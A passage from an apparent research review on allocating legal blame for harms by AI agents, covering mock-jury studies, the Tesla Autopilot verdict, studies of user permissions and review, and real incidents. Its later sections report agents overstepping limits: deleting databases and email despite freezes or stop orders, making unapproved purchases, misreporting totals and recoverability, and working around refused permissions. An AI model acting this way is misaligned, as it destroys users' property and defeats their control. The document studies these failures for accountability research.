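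These differences affect how much the author recovers and from whom. If a court deducts the victim's share from the $100,000 and makes each defendant pay only its own, the author gets $90,000 under P167's answer, with $55,000 from the company and $35,000 from the editor who uploaded the manuscript. Under P033's answer, he gets $75,000, with $30,000 from the company and $45,000 from the editor. If the editor can't pay, the author loses that portion too.

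Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 per cent) showed absolute leakage. The blame went only to the user in 31 of these, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. The researchers ignored changes of up to one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

The proportional measure gives a much lower figure. It excludes two judgments that put all the fault on the AI, which left nothing to rescale. Of the other 95, 26 (27 per cent) showed proportional leakage, with 13 to the user only, 10 to the victim only and 3 to both. Most of the absolute leakage therefore came from jurors who kept roughly the same split of fault among the three remaining parties or shifted it towards the deployer.

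Which figure is more informative depends on who ought to answer for an AI system. The absolute standard treats the system like an employee, whose fault American courts add to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19 per cent on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer, so the court held the employer answerable for 64 per cent. The proportional standard resembles what courts do when one wrongdoer is bankrupt. In a 1983 California case, the court raised the shares of the two solvent parties from 10 and 40 per cent to 20 and 80.

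Comparing an AI agent to an employee is complicated because the user is the one who gives the agent work. Someone who thinks of Ruth as the assistant's boss would expect her to take on its share of the blame, and would see P167's answer as blame leaking to the company. Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to the view that the deployer should absorb all the blame, but "leakage" is a loaded word for a juror's refusal to assign it that way.

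The proportional figure of 27 per cent is the better evidence that removing the AI makes some people harsher towards users and victims. But it counts only movements away from the deployer, and some jurors moved the other way, as P167 did, so it isn't a net figure. The experiment also had no group that divided the fault twice with the AI on the list both times, so some jurors may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI's removal. Three-quarters of all judgments on the four cases gave the AI no fault to reassign, and proportional leakage appeared in about one in fifteen of the total.

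People also didn't readily blame the company once they could no longer blame the AI. In the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, where the company's product had done no damage, the deployer received no fault in 93 of 106 judgments, according to a tally of second-round answers from about a quarter of the participants. Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans's research on real civil juries, which points in a similar direction. The jurors she studied held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but apparently not just because companies have more money, and they were often suspicious of injured people who sued.

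### How well the path model predicted the shares

The experiment also tested Malle and colleagues' path model on legal fault. Nguyen and colleagues turned the model into a ranking of fault. A party that didn't cause the harm ranks lowest. A party that caused it by accident ranks higher if it had either the duty or the ability to prevent it, and higher again if it had both. A party that caused the harm on purpose ranks highest. In the data-loss case, Mr V had both the duty and the ability, while Mr U and the company each had only the ability. Under this ranking, Mr V should get the most fault, and Mr U and the company about the same amount.

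The researchers checked how each juror divided the fault against that juror's own answers to the yes-or-no questions. A judgment passed if higher-ranked parties got at least as much fault as lower-ranked ones, equally ranked parties were within 10 points of each other, and parties that hadn't caused the harm got almost nothing. About 45 per cent of judgments met all three conditions. Without the equal-rank condition, about 79 per cent passed.

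The results for pairs of parties that had both caused the harm by accident explain why. When one party ranked higher, it got at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled each juror's three shares at random. When the two had identical profiles, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent after shuffling. On a scale where 0 is no better than shuffling and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.62 on the ranked pairs and 0.14 on the identical ones.

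The path model predicts well which party will get more fault when the parties' duties and abilities differ. It predicts poorly how fault will be split between the user and the company in a case like Mr U's, where the two look alike in the model's terms. This isn't entirely the model's failure, since Malle and colleagues never claimed that all duties are equally strong, and a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish a company that could have added a confirmation prompt for all its customers from a man who could have typed one more sentence. The model's success is also less impressive because the one-line statements had coached participants to see each case in its terms. A juror who has to work out unaided whether Mr U had a duty to mention his neighbour's data might rank the parties differently.

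### When jurors know what a percentage costs

American states have different rules for turning shares of fault into money, and some set a threshold where one percentage point decides whether somebody gets everything or nothing. Jurors who know the rule might adjust their view of the facts to reach the payment they want. In the third round, Nguyen and colleagues taught two-thirds of participants a rule with a threshold, while the rest learned only that a victim's share reduces the payment and that each defendant pays its own share. Everybody then divided the fault again, with a calculator that showed the resulting payments.

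The table shows how much more often jurors who knew about a cliff ended up on the side that favoured the victim than jurors who didn't.

| Rule | Where the cliff is | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| Modified comparative negligence | A victim with 50% or more gets nothing | 4.7 (−3.0 to 12.5) |
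| Joint and several liability | A defendant with any fault can owe the victim's whole award | 0.6 (−6.4 to 7.5) |
| Modified joint and several liability | A defendant with 51% or more can owe the victim's whole award | 6.8 (−1.3 to 14.9) |

None of the four differences is reliable on its own, but together they come to 3.9 points, which is barely statistically significant. Only 10 of the 258 judgments by jurors who knew about a cliff crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, where jurors did not know about the cliff, 3 of the 131 judgments crossed the same line.

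One of the ten came from a juror on the data-loss case who had given Mr V 50 per cent, the company 30 and Mr U 20. Under the rule this juror learned, a victim with 50 per cent gets nothing. The juror then changed Mr V's share to 49, which raised his payment from nothing to $51,000, and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. Another juror, on the manuscript case, raised the company's share from 10 per cent to 51, the figure at which it would owe the author's whole award. The juror justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which was not in the story. None of the jurors who crossed a cliff and explained themselves acknowledged the rule or its effect on the payment, though one wrote that the company "should be fined at a higher rate".

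Mock jurors had reasons to keep their answers that real jurors lack. They had already divided the fault twice and could see their earlier answers, so anyone who wanted to look consistent would have left them unchanged. Few of them were near some of the cut-offs at which a victim recovers nothing. In the cases meant to test contributory negligence, only 23 per cent of judgments gave the victim between 1 and 20 per cent of the fault, the range in which the researchers thought jurors would be most tempted to reduce it to zero. Best and Donohue's 2012 comparison of real verdicts, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found a larger shift. Juries in states where a victim with 51 per cent or more of the fault recovers nothing were less likely to put the victim above 50 per cent than juries in states without a cut-off. States differ in other ways too, so the rule may not be the reason. Nguyen and colleagues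 rely on the small size of their own effect in proposing that careless deployers and users should each be liable for the whole loss.

### Who deserves blame and who should pay

Jurors who divide fault are also deciding who pays, but people don't always think payment should match fault. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people how much the users and developers of machines should pay in 37 invented cases from the book *How Humans Judge Machines*, by Hidalgo and colleagues. Participants expected developers to pay more than users. The amounts varied widely from case to case, partly according to how wrong the conduct seemed and whether it had a victim.

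This result is more favorable to the user than most of the evidence on blame. People might expect a company to pay more because it profits from the machine, because it could have built it better, or simply because it can afford to. An American judge gave a version of the last reason in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, arguing that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. But the study doesn't distinguish these motives, and its cases cover many kinds of machines, most of them unlike an assistant that takes instructions from one person.

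In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), 3,315 Americans judged responsibility and punishment separately, both for an AI program, robot or human and for the others whom the law could hold liable. Those who judged a machine also said whether punishing it would reform it, deter others or give it what it deserved. A jury cannot punish an AI system, but it can punish the company by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation, as a jury did in a case against Tesla.

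### The Tesla verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla (Reuters, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025).

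Autopilot isn't an AI agent like Ruth's assistant, because the driver has to watch the road the whole time. It also failed to stop, rather than going beyond what McGee had asked of it. But the jury faced the same task as the mock jurors in their second round. The case involved a user, a company and victims, and the machine couldn't take a share of the fault. The two sides also argued about things that matter for agents. Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* (2025) reports that the victims' lawyer said Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on small roads it wasn't designed for, and that the name encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla's lawyer replied that the company warns drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and that McGee had passed through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing.

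McGee testified that he had "trusted the technology too much". He had been very careless and had admitted it from the start, yet the jury still put a third of the responsibility on Tesla. The company's warnings evidently didn't clear it completely. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody knows whether Tesla's share was for the system's failure to brake, for the missing restriction on where it could operate, or for the name "Autopilot". We also can't know how much blame the jurors would have given to Autopilot itself, or whether some of that blame ended up with McGee.

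The jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault but ordered it to pay about $243 million. That total combines Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation, about $42.6 million, with $200 million in punitive damages. McGee owes nothing under the verdict because he was not a defendant. He had already settled a separate case with the victims, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits what it owes to $172 million, which the victims dispute.

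The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, filed a brief supporting Tesla, citing the 67 per cent finding as a reason to cancel the punitive damages. The foundation also points out that the case went to trial solely on strict liability, which makes a company pay for a defective product whether or not it was careless. So the 33 per cent doesn't by itself mean that the jurors thought Tesla had behaved badly. The punitive award does suggest it, because the judge had told them that gross negligence means a conscious disregard for other people's safety (the law firm Hanson Bridgett, 2025).

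The Miami jurors deliberated for about seven hours, while Nguyen and colleagues' participants worked alone and never had to defend their numbers. Deliberation could reduce leakage if a juror argues that a company should answer for its product, or increase it if a juror argues that the victim should have kept a backup. Neither the experiment nor a single verdict can show which is more likely.

The case was also unusual because the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, and that in most states a driver with 67 per cent of the fault would collect nothing. Users of AI agents can be in the same position, since the files an agent deletes or the money it spends are often their own. If Ruth's assistant had destroyed $10,000 worth of her own plans and a jury had given her 67 per cent of the fault, she would recover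 $3,300 in a state that simply deducts her share and nothing in most other states.

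## Studies of how users grant permissions and check an agent's work

People who blame Ruth for giving her assistant access to the theatre's whole drive assume that she could have set tighter limits, or would have noticed the trouble in time to stop it. In the path model, this ability is called capacity, and blame for an unintended harm depends on it. Nguyen and colleagues told their mock jurors in one line what each party could have done, so the jurors didn't have to work it out. Other researchers have given people agents to supervise and recorded what they allowed, checked and missed. Most of these studies don't cover who deserves blame, but they show how well users limit and check agents in practice.

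### Users who write their own rules

The most direct test is an experiment that Ting Yan ran in August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan recruited Americans who didn't work in the software industry, so they resembled Ruth more than they resembled programmers. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to wrapping up a trip. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The other seven overreached:

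- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- reading private messages

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information). Yan received 121 complete submissions and analysed 113 after applying exclusion criteria registered in advance.

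| | Approved every action | Automatic review | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote rules in advance blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action, a reliable difference. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

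The rules failed mainly because most of them put off the decision. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. They chose "never" for 16 rules, which stopped 31 overreaching actions but also blocked 11 necessary ones.

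People who chose "never" got no prompts in that category, so the prompts went to participants who were probably more permissive. That may explain part of the high approval rate, but it can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the overall figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan's data don't show why people who had written rules were more willing to approve.

Participants had reason to choose "ask me first" because they didn't know what would come up that day, and a blanket ban might have blocked something they needed. But they sometimes approved the kinds of actions they had said beforehand an assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where they got a prompt about such an action.

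Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, with no reliable difference between groups. None of the arrangements hindered necessary work much. Writing rules led to about two-fifths fewer prompts than approving everything, but it didn't reliably save time. A user in the third group's position would therefore have had little sign that the rules were protecting them less.

The experiment has weaknesses. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. The result was similar among the 94 participants from the first stage, where the gap between the rules group and the group asked to approve each action was 25 points. No real money or files were at stake. More importantly, Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, even if the participant wanted it. In the group asked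 to approve each action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport, so most people probably saw the call as helpful, and some may have wanted the lounge pass.

The timesheet is a better comparison with Ruth's case, because few people want an assistant to permanently delete a work record that they didn't ask it to touch. The prompt plainly described the deletion, but 12 of the 34 people who approved every action allowed it, as did 17 of the 29 in the rules group who got the prompt. Common mistakes can still be careless, but an observer who thinks no sensible person would have clicked "approve" in version (d) expects more of Ruth than many people manage with a single file.

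### When the prompts keep coming

Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, while people who use agents at work answer permission prompts every day. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions.

These practitioners have sensible rules of thumb for granting permissions. Most (81 per cent) said they were more likely to grant access with clear bounds, and 98 per cent were more likely to grant read-only access. When an agent requested permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 77 per cent said they checked the request more carefully. If a request didn't fit the task, 67 per cent were less likely to grant it. Practitioners also consider whether an action can be undone. One interviewee preferred to carry out deletions personally, and relied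 on backups and on software that keeps old versions of files.

These habits weaken as users tire. In the survey, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them, and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that without blanket approval "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent. The study also cites a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93 per cent of its prompts. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. But the survey respondents were volunteers recruited through contacts and social media, and they probably overstated how careful they were.

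Even skilled users who set limits had trouble. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. This is close to version (b), except that the user is a professional instead of Ruth. Another interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Anyone judging that user would need to know that refusing one action doesn't necessarily stop an agent from taking another with the same effect.

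*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had chosen "YOLO mode", a setting that lets the agent do everything without asking. In 31, the permission prompt didn't explain what would happen. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

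The case for blaming users is clearest when they switch off permission prompts, because, like Alicke's locked-out householder, they could have kept control. But these users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session, so whether the choice was reckless depends partly on what else the product offered. Allowing everything looks careless if the user could have allowed routine actions and kept prompts for deletions, but more of the blame belongs to the deployer if the only options were hundreds of prompts or none.

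Most of these professionals also had an easier time overseeing their agents than many users will. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, most at well-resourced technology firms and 12 at the same one. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they didn't need to watch the work live and could review it more easily afterwards. Longer tasks give users more to check and more time for their attention to lapse.

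### Checking work that looks finished

People who don't watch an agent closely may still catch its mistakes by checking the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, and in another third it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the rest, it contained a "silent defect", an error that the checks missed. In one such task, the program was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

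Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. They rarely suspected they had missed the others. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, users did more than run the required checks, but much of what they did couldn't have exposed the defect, such as rerunning an example they already had or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk that arose from the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects by other means. If a log had recorded only whether users had "reviewed" the work, nearly all of them would have seemed diligent.

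Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, though the advanced and beginner groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. An agent can therefore do work that its user can't check, and practice at delegating doesn't seem to make users better at checking. Someone like Ruth can manage a busy theatre without being able to read a command her assistant proposes.

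People may also become less vigilant after an agent succeeds. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it fits what researchers have long observed in people who supervise reliable machines.

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to the user isn't enough to establish meaningful human responsibility, but their own interviews suggest an exception. Before the experiment, they interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said of accepting work unchecked, "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good," and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Some participants in the experiment also said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Someone who knowingly skips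 a check deserves more blame than someone who checks and misses the problem, though the record may look the same in both cases.

The rate of 39 per cent applies to these errors. Participants caught 75 per cent of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest. Checking code for defects also differs from checking whether an agent went beyond its task. A list of forty deleted files would be easier to check than a program, if the assistant shows the list and the user knows which files matter.

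Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the failures they considered most severe as also the hardest to notice. People who thought a failure plausible but had never experienced it expected it to be harder to notice than people who had experienced it did. The survey collected opinions about invented scenarios and did not test whether users detect failures, but the results support Malle and colleagues' view that a repeated harm deserves more blame.

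### An agent with a job title

The way a company describes an agent may also affect how closely people check it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 per cent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed responses from the 813 who passed an attention check.

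Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budgets in which the researchers had planted errors. Managers in the same field received the same documents but read different accounts of who had drafted them. One group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool, and another that the drafts came from Alex, a recent hire who reported to them. A third read that the drafter was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had joined their team six months earlier and appeared on the department's organizational chart.

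Among all the managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool did not reliably change how well they found errors, how often they asked for another reviewer or whom they held accountable. Those who thought they had used a tool assigned 59 per cent of the accountability to themselves, 21 per cent to their team and 14 per cent to the AI.

The label did matter to managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

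| Managers with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | about 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that a manager caught with the share of the manager's corrections that were right. Wiles and colleagues report the 7-point fall as a 16 per cent drop. They found no similar pattern when the human Alex wrote the draft.

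These results come from a small part of the sample. If the 23 per cent share held among those analysed, the subgroup had about 190 people, or roughly 60 per label. The researchers also tested whether the label's effect differed between managers with and without AI agents on their charts. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level for accuracy and requests for review, but only at the 10 per cent level for accountability. So the evidence is weakest for the finding most relevant to blame, that a job title moves responsibility from the manager to the machine.

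The extra requests for review also seem to reflect better judgement about when work needed another check, rather than just an attempt to avoid work. The experiment paid managers for requesting another reviewer if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them if they had caught more. In organisations with AI agents on their charts, managers who thought they were reviewing ALEX-3's work checked it less well than those who thought they had used a tool, but they were right about whether to request another reviewer about 17 points more often.

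Public accounts of the study differ in how carefully they report its results. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from the consultancy where several of the researchers work, reports 18 per cent fewer errors found and the shifts in accountability as results of a study of more than 1,200 managers. It doesn't mention that these effects appeared only in a minority of participants. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research initiative, makes this clear. It also describes an organisation whose agent is called Kevin and where people respond to an error by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

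Joo's participants, who found a humanlike AI more at fault, were judging someone else's AI, while these managers were dividing responsibility for their own work. An agent's name may therefore affect both outside observers and the agent's users.

### Agents that rarely ask

A user has less to catch if the agent asks when something is unclear. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask. They adapted 48 tasks that involve files, data and software tools. For each task, they wrote a complete version and six others that left the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent could do either ambiguous or unstated. They ran every version three times with each combination of five AI models and four harnesses (the surrounding software that gives a model its information and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

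| What was unclear | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | not reported here |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

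Agents asked for clarification least often when the limits were unclear, which is when overstepping is most likely. This is probably because an agent needs a goal to proceed but can finish a task without knowing its limits. The user then gets a finished task and no sign that anything went wrong.

Huang and colleagues judged every run against the complete version's limits, including those the agent hadn't seen, so the 4.7 per cent doesn't mean that agents defied their users. A sensible assistant might have guessed some of the unseen limits. In a task to create a storage area, for instance, agents read a file of administrator credentials. The researchers had also placed tools in each task that could break the limits, so agents probably overstepped more often than they would in ordinary work. Nobody answered the questions that agents did ask.

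Agents kept to clearly stated limits in 98.7 per cent of runs, which is more encouraging for version (c) than Wang and colleagues' warning about typed bans. But they still broke the limits in roughly one run in 77, and someone who uses an agent several times a day would reach 77 tasks within weeks. Even so, Ruth could reasonably have expected her ban to work.

The results are less favourable to the user in version (b), since they suggest that stating a limit is one of the most useful things a user can do. But people can state only the limits they think of. Ruth asked for files to be sorted into subfolders and had no obvious reason to tell the agent not to delete any.

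How often an agent asks also depends on the harness, the product around the model, which made more difference than the choice of model. Across the six unclear versions, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. A deployer that chooses or builds the harness therefore has some control over whether its agent asks before acting, which in the path model is a capacity to prevent some of these harms.

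### Design measures, tested and untested

Several measures might prevent overstepping or make it easier to catch, but few have direct evidence behind them.

The recommendation to give agents narrow access by default is an inference. The restriction works while it is in place, since an agent that can't delete files won't delete them. But none of these studies tested whether users keep a narrow default or widen it as soon as it interrupts them, and the reports of YOLO mode suggest that many would widen it. Yan's participants rarely chose firm bans for themselves, which is a reason for a deployer to set the default instead of asking each user to write one. Yan also proposes narrower rules, such as allowing messages to people the user has already approved but asking about new ones. Such rules would avoid the choice between a total ban and constant prompts, but they are also untested.

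The evidence partly supports having agents ask before irreversible acts. When Yan's assistant asked everyone in the first group about permanently deleting the timesheet, 22 of 34 refused. That group had to answer 18 prompts, however, and nobody tested a system that asks only about irreversible acts. Yan's results don't support the simple idea that people read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, since the two groups with fewer prompts approved more of the overreach they were asked about. Those groups still got prompts about trivial matters, so rarer and more serious prompts might do better. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm steps along the way instead of only at the end, but that preference doesn't show that they catch more problems that way.

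The case for undo is also an inference. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, or a way to reverse it afterwards. The researchers who interviewed software practitioners suggest that prompts should state whether an action can be undone. A recycle bin would have saved Tomasz's plans in all four versions of the folder case, whatever Ruth had typed, set or clicked. But undo can't fix all of Yan's seven overreaching actions, since reading bank transactions or private messages can't be reversed, and deleting a public post doesn't make people who saw it forget it.

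A randomised experiment has directly tested only one of these measures, dropping job titles. The evidence supports it in organisations that already treat agents as staff, but gives little reason to expect an effect elsewhere. Wiles and colleagues also recommend naming a person accountable for each agent's work and setting minimum standards for review, but did not test either measure.

Nobody has tested separate records of what the user asked and what the settings allowed. Of the practitioners surveyed, 58 per cent wanted lasting logs of what an agent had done, and 46 per cent wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed. Longer logs alone might not help users much while the agent is working, since 42 per cent said they sometimes skip an agent's account of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information. They would be most useful afterwards, when people argue about who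 was responsible. In version (b), the two records would show that Ruth asked only for files to be moved and that the settings allowed deletion anywhere on the drive. A third entry would need to show whether she or the deployer had chosen those settings. In version (d), a log that recorded her click but not the prompt's wording or whether she had opened the list would make it easy to turn her into a moral crumple zone.

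## Real incidents and who was blamed for them

After a real incident, the user and the companies give their own accounts of what the user typed and what the agent could access, and each has something to lose. Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 resemble the folder case or test its limits, and someone publicly said who was at fault in each.

| Incident | Nearest version | User | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
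| Operator buys eggs, 2025 | (a), though the request was narrower | A newspaper columnist | The user |
| Replit's agent deletes a database, July 2025 | (c) | A software investor | The user |
| Kiro deletes part of a live system, December 2025 | (b) | An Amazon engineer | Amazon and its customers |
| OpenClaw deletes email, February 2026 | (c), with orders to stop | A director at Meta | The user |
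| Cursor's agent deletes a database, April 2026 | (b) and (c) together | The founder of a small software firm | His firm and its customers |
| An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal, June 2026 | None | OpenAI itself | The Australian government |

These cases are not a representative sample. Four became public because the user was angry or embarrassed and had an audience. One was a columnist, and the other three posted on X. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* reports that the post about Cursor got 4.5 million views in 48 hours. A theatre manager who lost forty files would probably have complained to the deployer's help desk, and nobody else would have heard of it.

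None of the six incidents resembles version (d), in which Ruth approves the deletions. Such cases could be common and still rarely reach the press, because a user who clicked "approve" has a weaker grievance to publish. Press reports also tend to leave out the facts that matter most here, such as whether the agent needed approval and the scope of its actions. Wang and colleagues had to sort their incidents into just two levels of autonomy because reports rarely record these facts consistently.

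Nobody seems to have analysed public comments on such incidents systematically. Mittal and colleagues sorted Reddit complaints by the kind of failure, not by who got the blame. The reactions quoted below therefore illustrate some opinions but don't show how common they are. Many come from programmers, who know what a safe set-up looks like and may judge a careless user more harshly than other people would.

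### What the user had said

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to find "the cheapest set of a dozen eggs" that he could get delivered. The agent needed to log in to his grocery accounts, and he didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved there. On one site, Operator found eggs for $5.99 with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart, a delivery service, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, he got a phone alert about a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards and got the total wrong.

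Fowler wrote that the AI "went rogue". He mentioned the saved cards but didn't treat them as his mistake. Neither did OpenAI, which told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company would have had difficulty blaming him, because its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, had said that Operator should ask for approval before actions "such as submitting an order". That promise made any ambiguity in Fowler's request less important.

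OpenAI also said it was improving how Operator detects ambiguous situations in which it should ask the user. The company treated ambiguity as a reason for the agent to ask, much as agency law does, and not as an excuse for guessing wrong. But OpenAI was apologizing over only $31, and a company facing a large claim might interpret the same request differently.

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a company called SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes the software. According to the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he ordered a code freeze, an outright ban on changes, and came back to find that the agent had erased his database of business contacts. Wang and colleagues quote the agent as writing that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, according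 to Fortune (2025), but he recovered it himself.

Lemkin blamed the product. The Stack quotes him asking how anyone could use it for real work "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database", and NDTV quotes him saying, "I will never trust Replit again." Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", said it should never have been possible, and offered a refund and an investigation. Replit then began separating live apps' databases from development databases and added a mode that limits the agent to planning.

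That last change affects how much blame Lemkin could fairly carry. SaaStr, which is Lemkin's own company and so not a neutral source, wrote that Replit's users previously had no way to discuss ideas with the agent without putting live code at risk. Replit's decision to add the mode supports this. If a typed freeze was the strongest limit available to him, he is easier to excuse than Ruth would be in a version of (c) where she could have switched deletion off. The blog post was a little less sympathetic, warning that people who build software by describing what they want may overestimate what coding agents can do.

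Summer Yue also gave her agent a written limit, but most of the public criticism fell on her. Yue directs alignment research at Meta's AI laboratory, where her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a small computer at her home, to clear out old email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in another inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

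The large inbox filled the agent's working memory, so the software compressed the earlier part of the session, including her instruction, and the agent kept deleting. A typed ban can therefore fail because it has dropped out of the agent's memory, without the agent ever deciding to ignore it.

Futurism's *Safety Last* reproduces part of the exchange. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", and the agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut it down there.

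When a programmer asked whether she had been testing the agent or had made a rookie mistake, Yue answered, "Rookie mistake tbh." In a reply quoted by PC Gamer, she explained that she had become overconfident because the same routine had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Similarly, people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment seemed to check less well after the agent had succeeded. Commenters were less forgiving, and many cited her job. Others told her the single word "stop" would have halted the agent.

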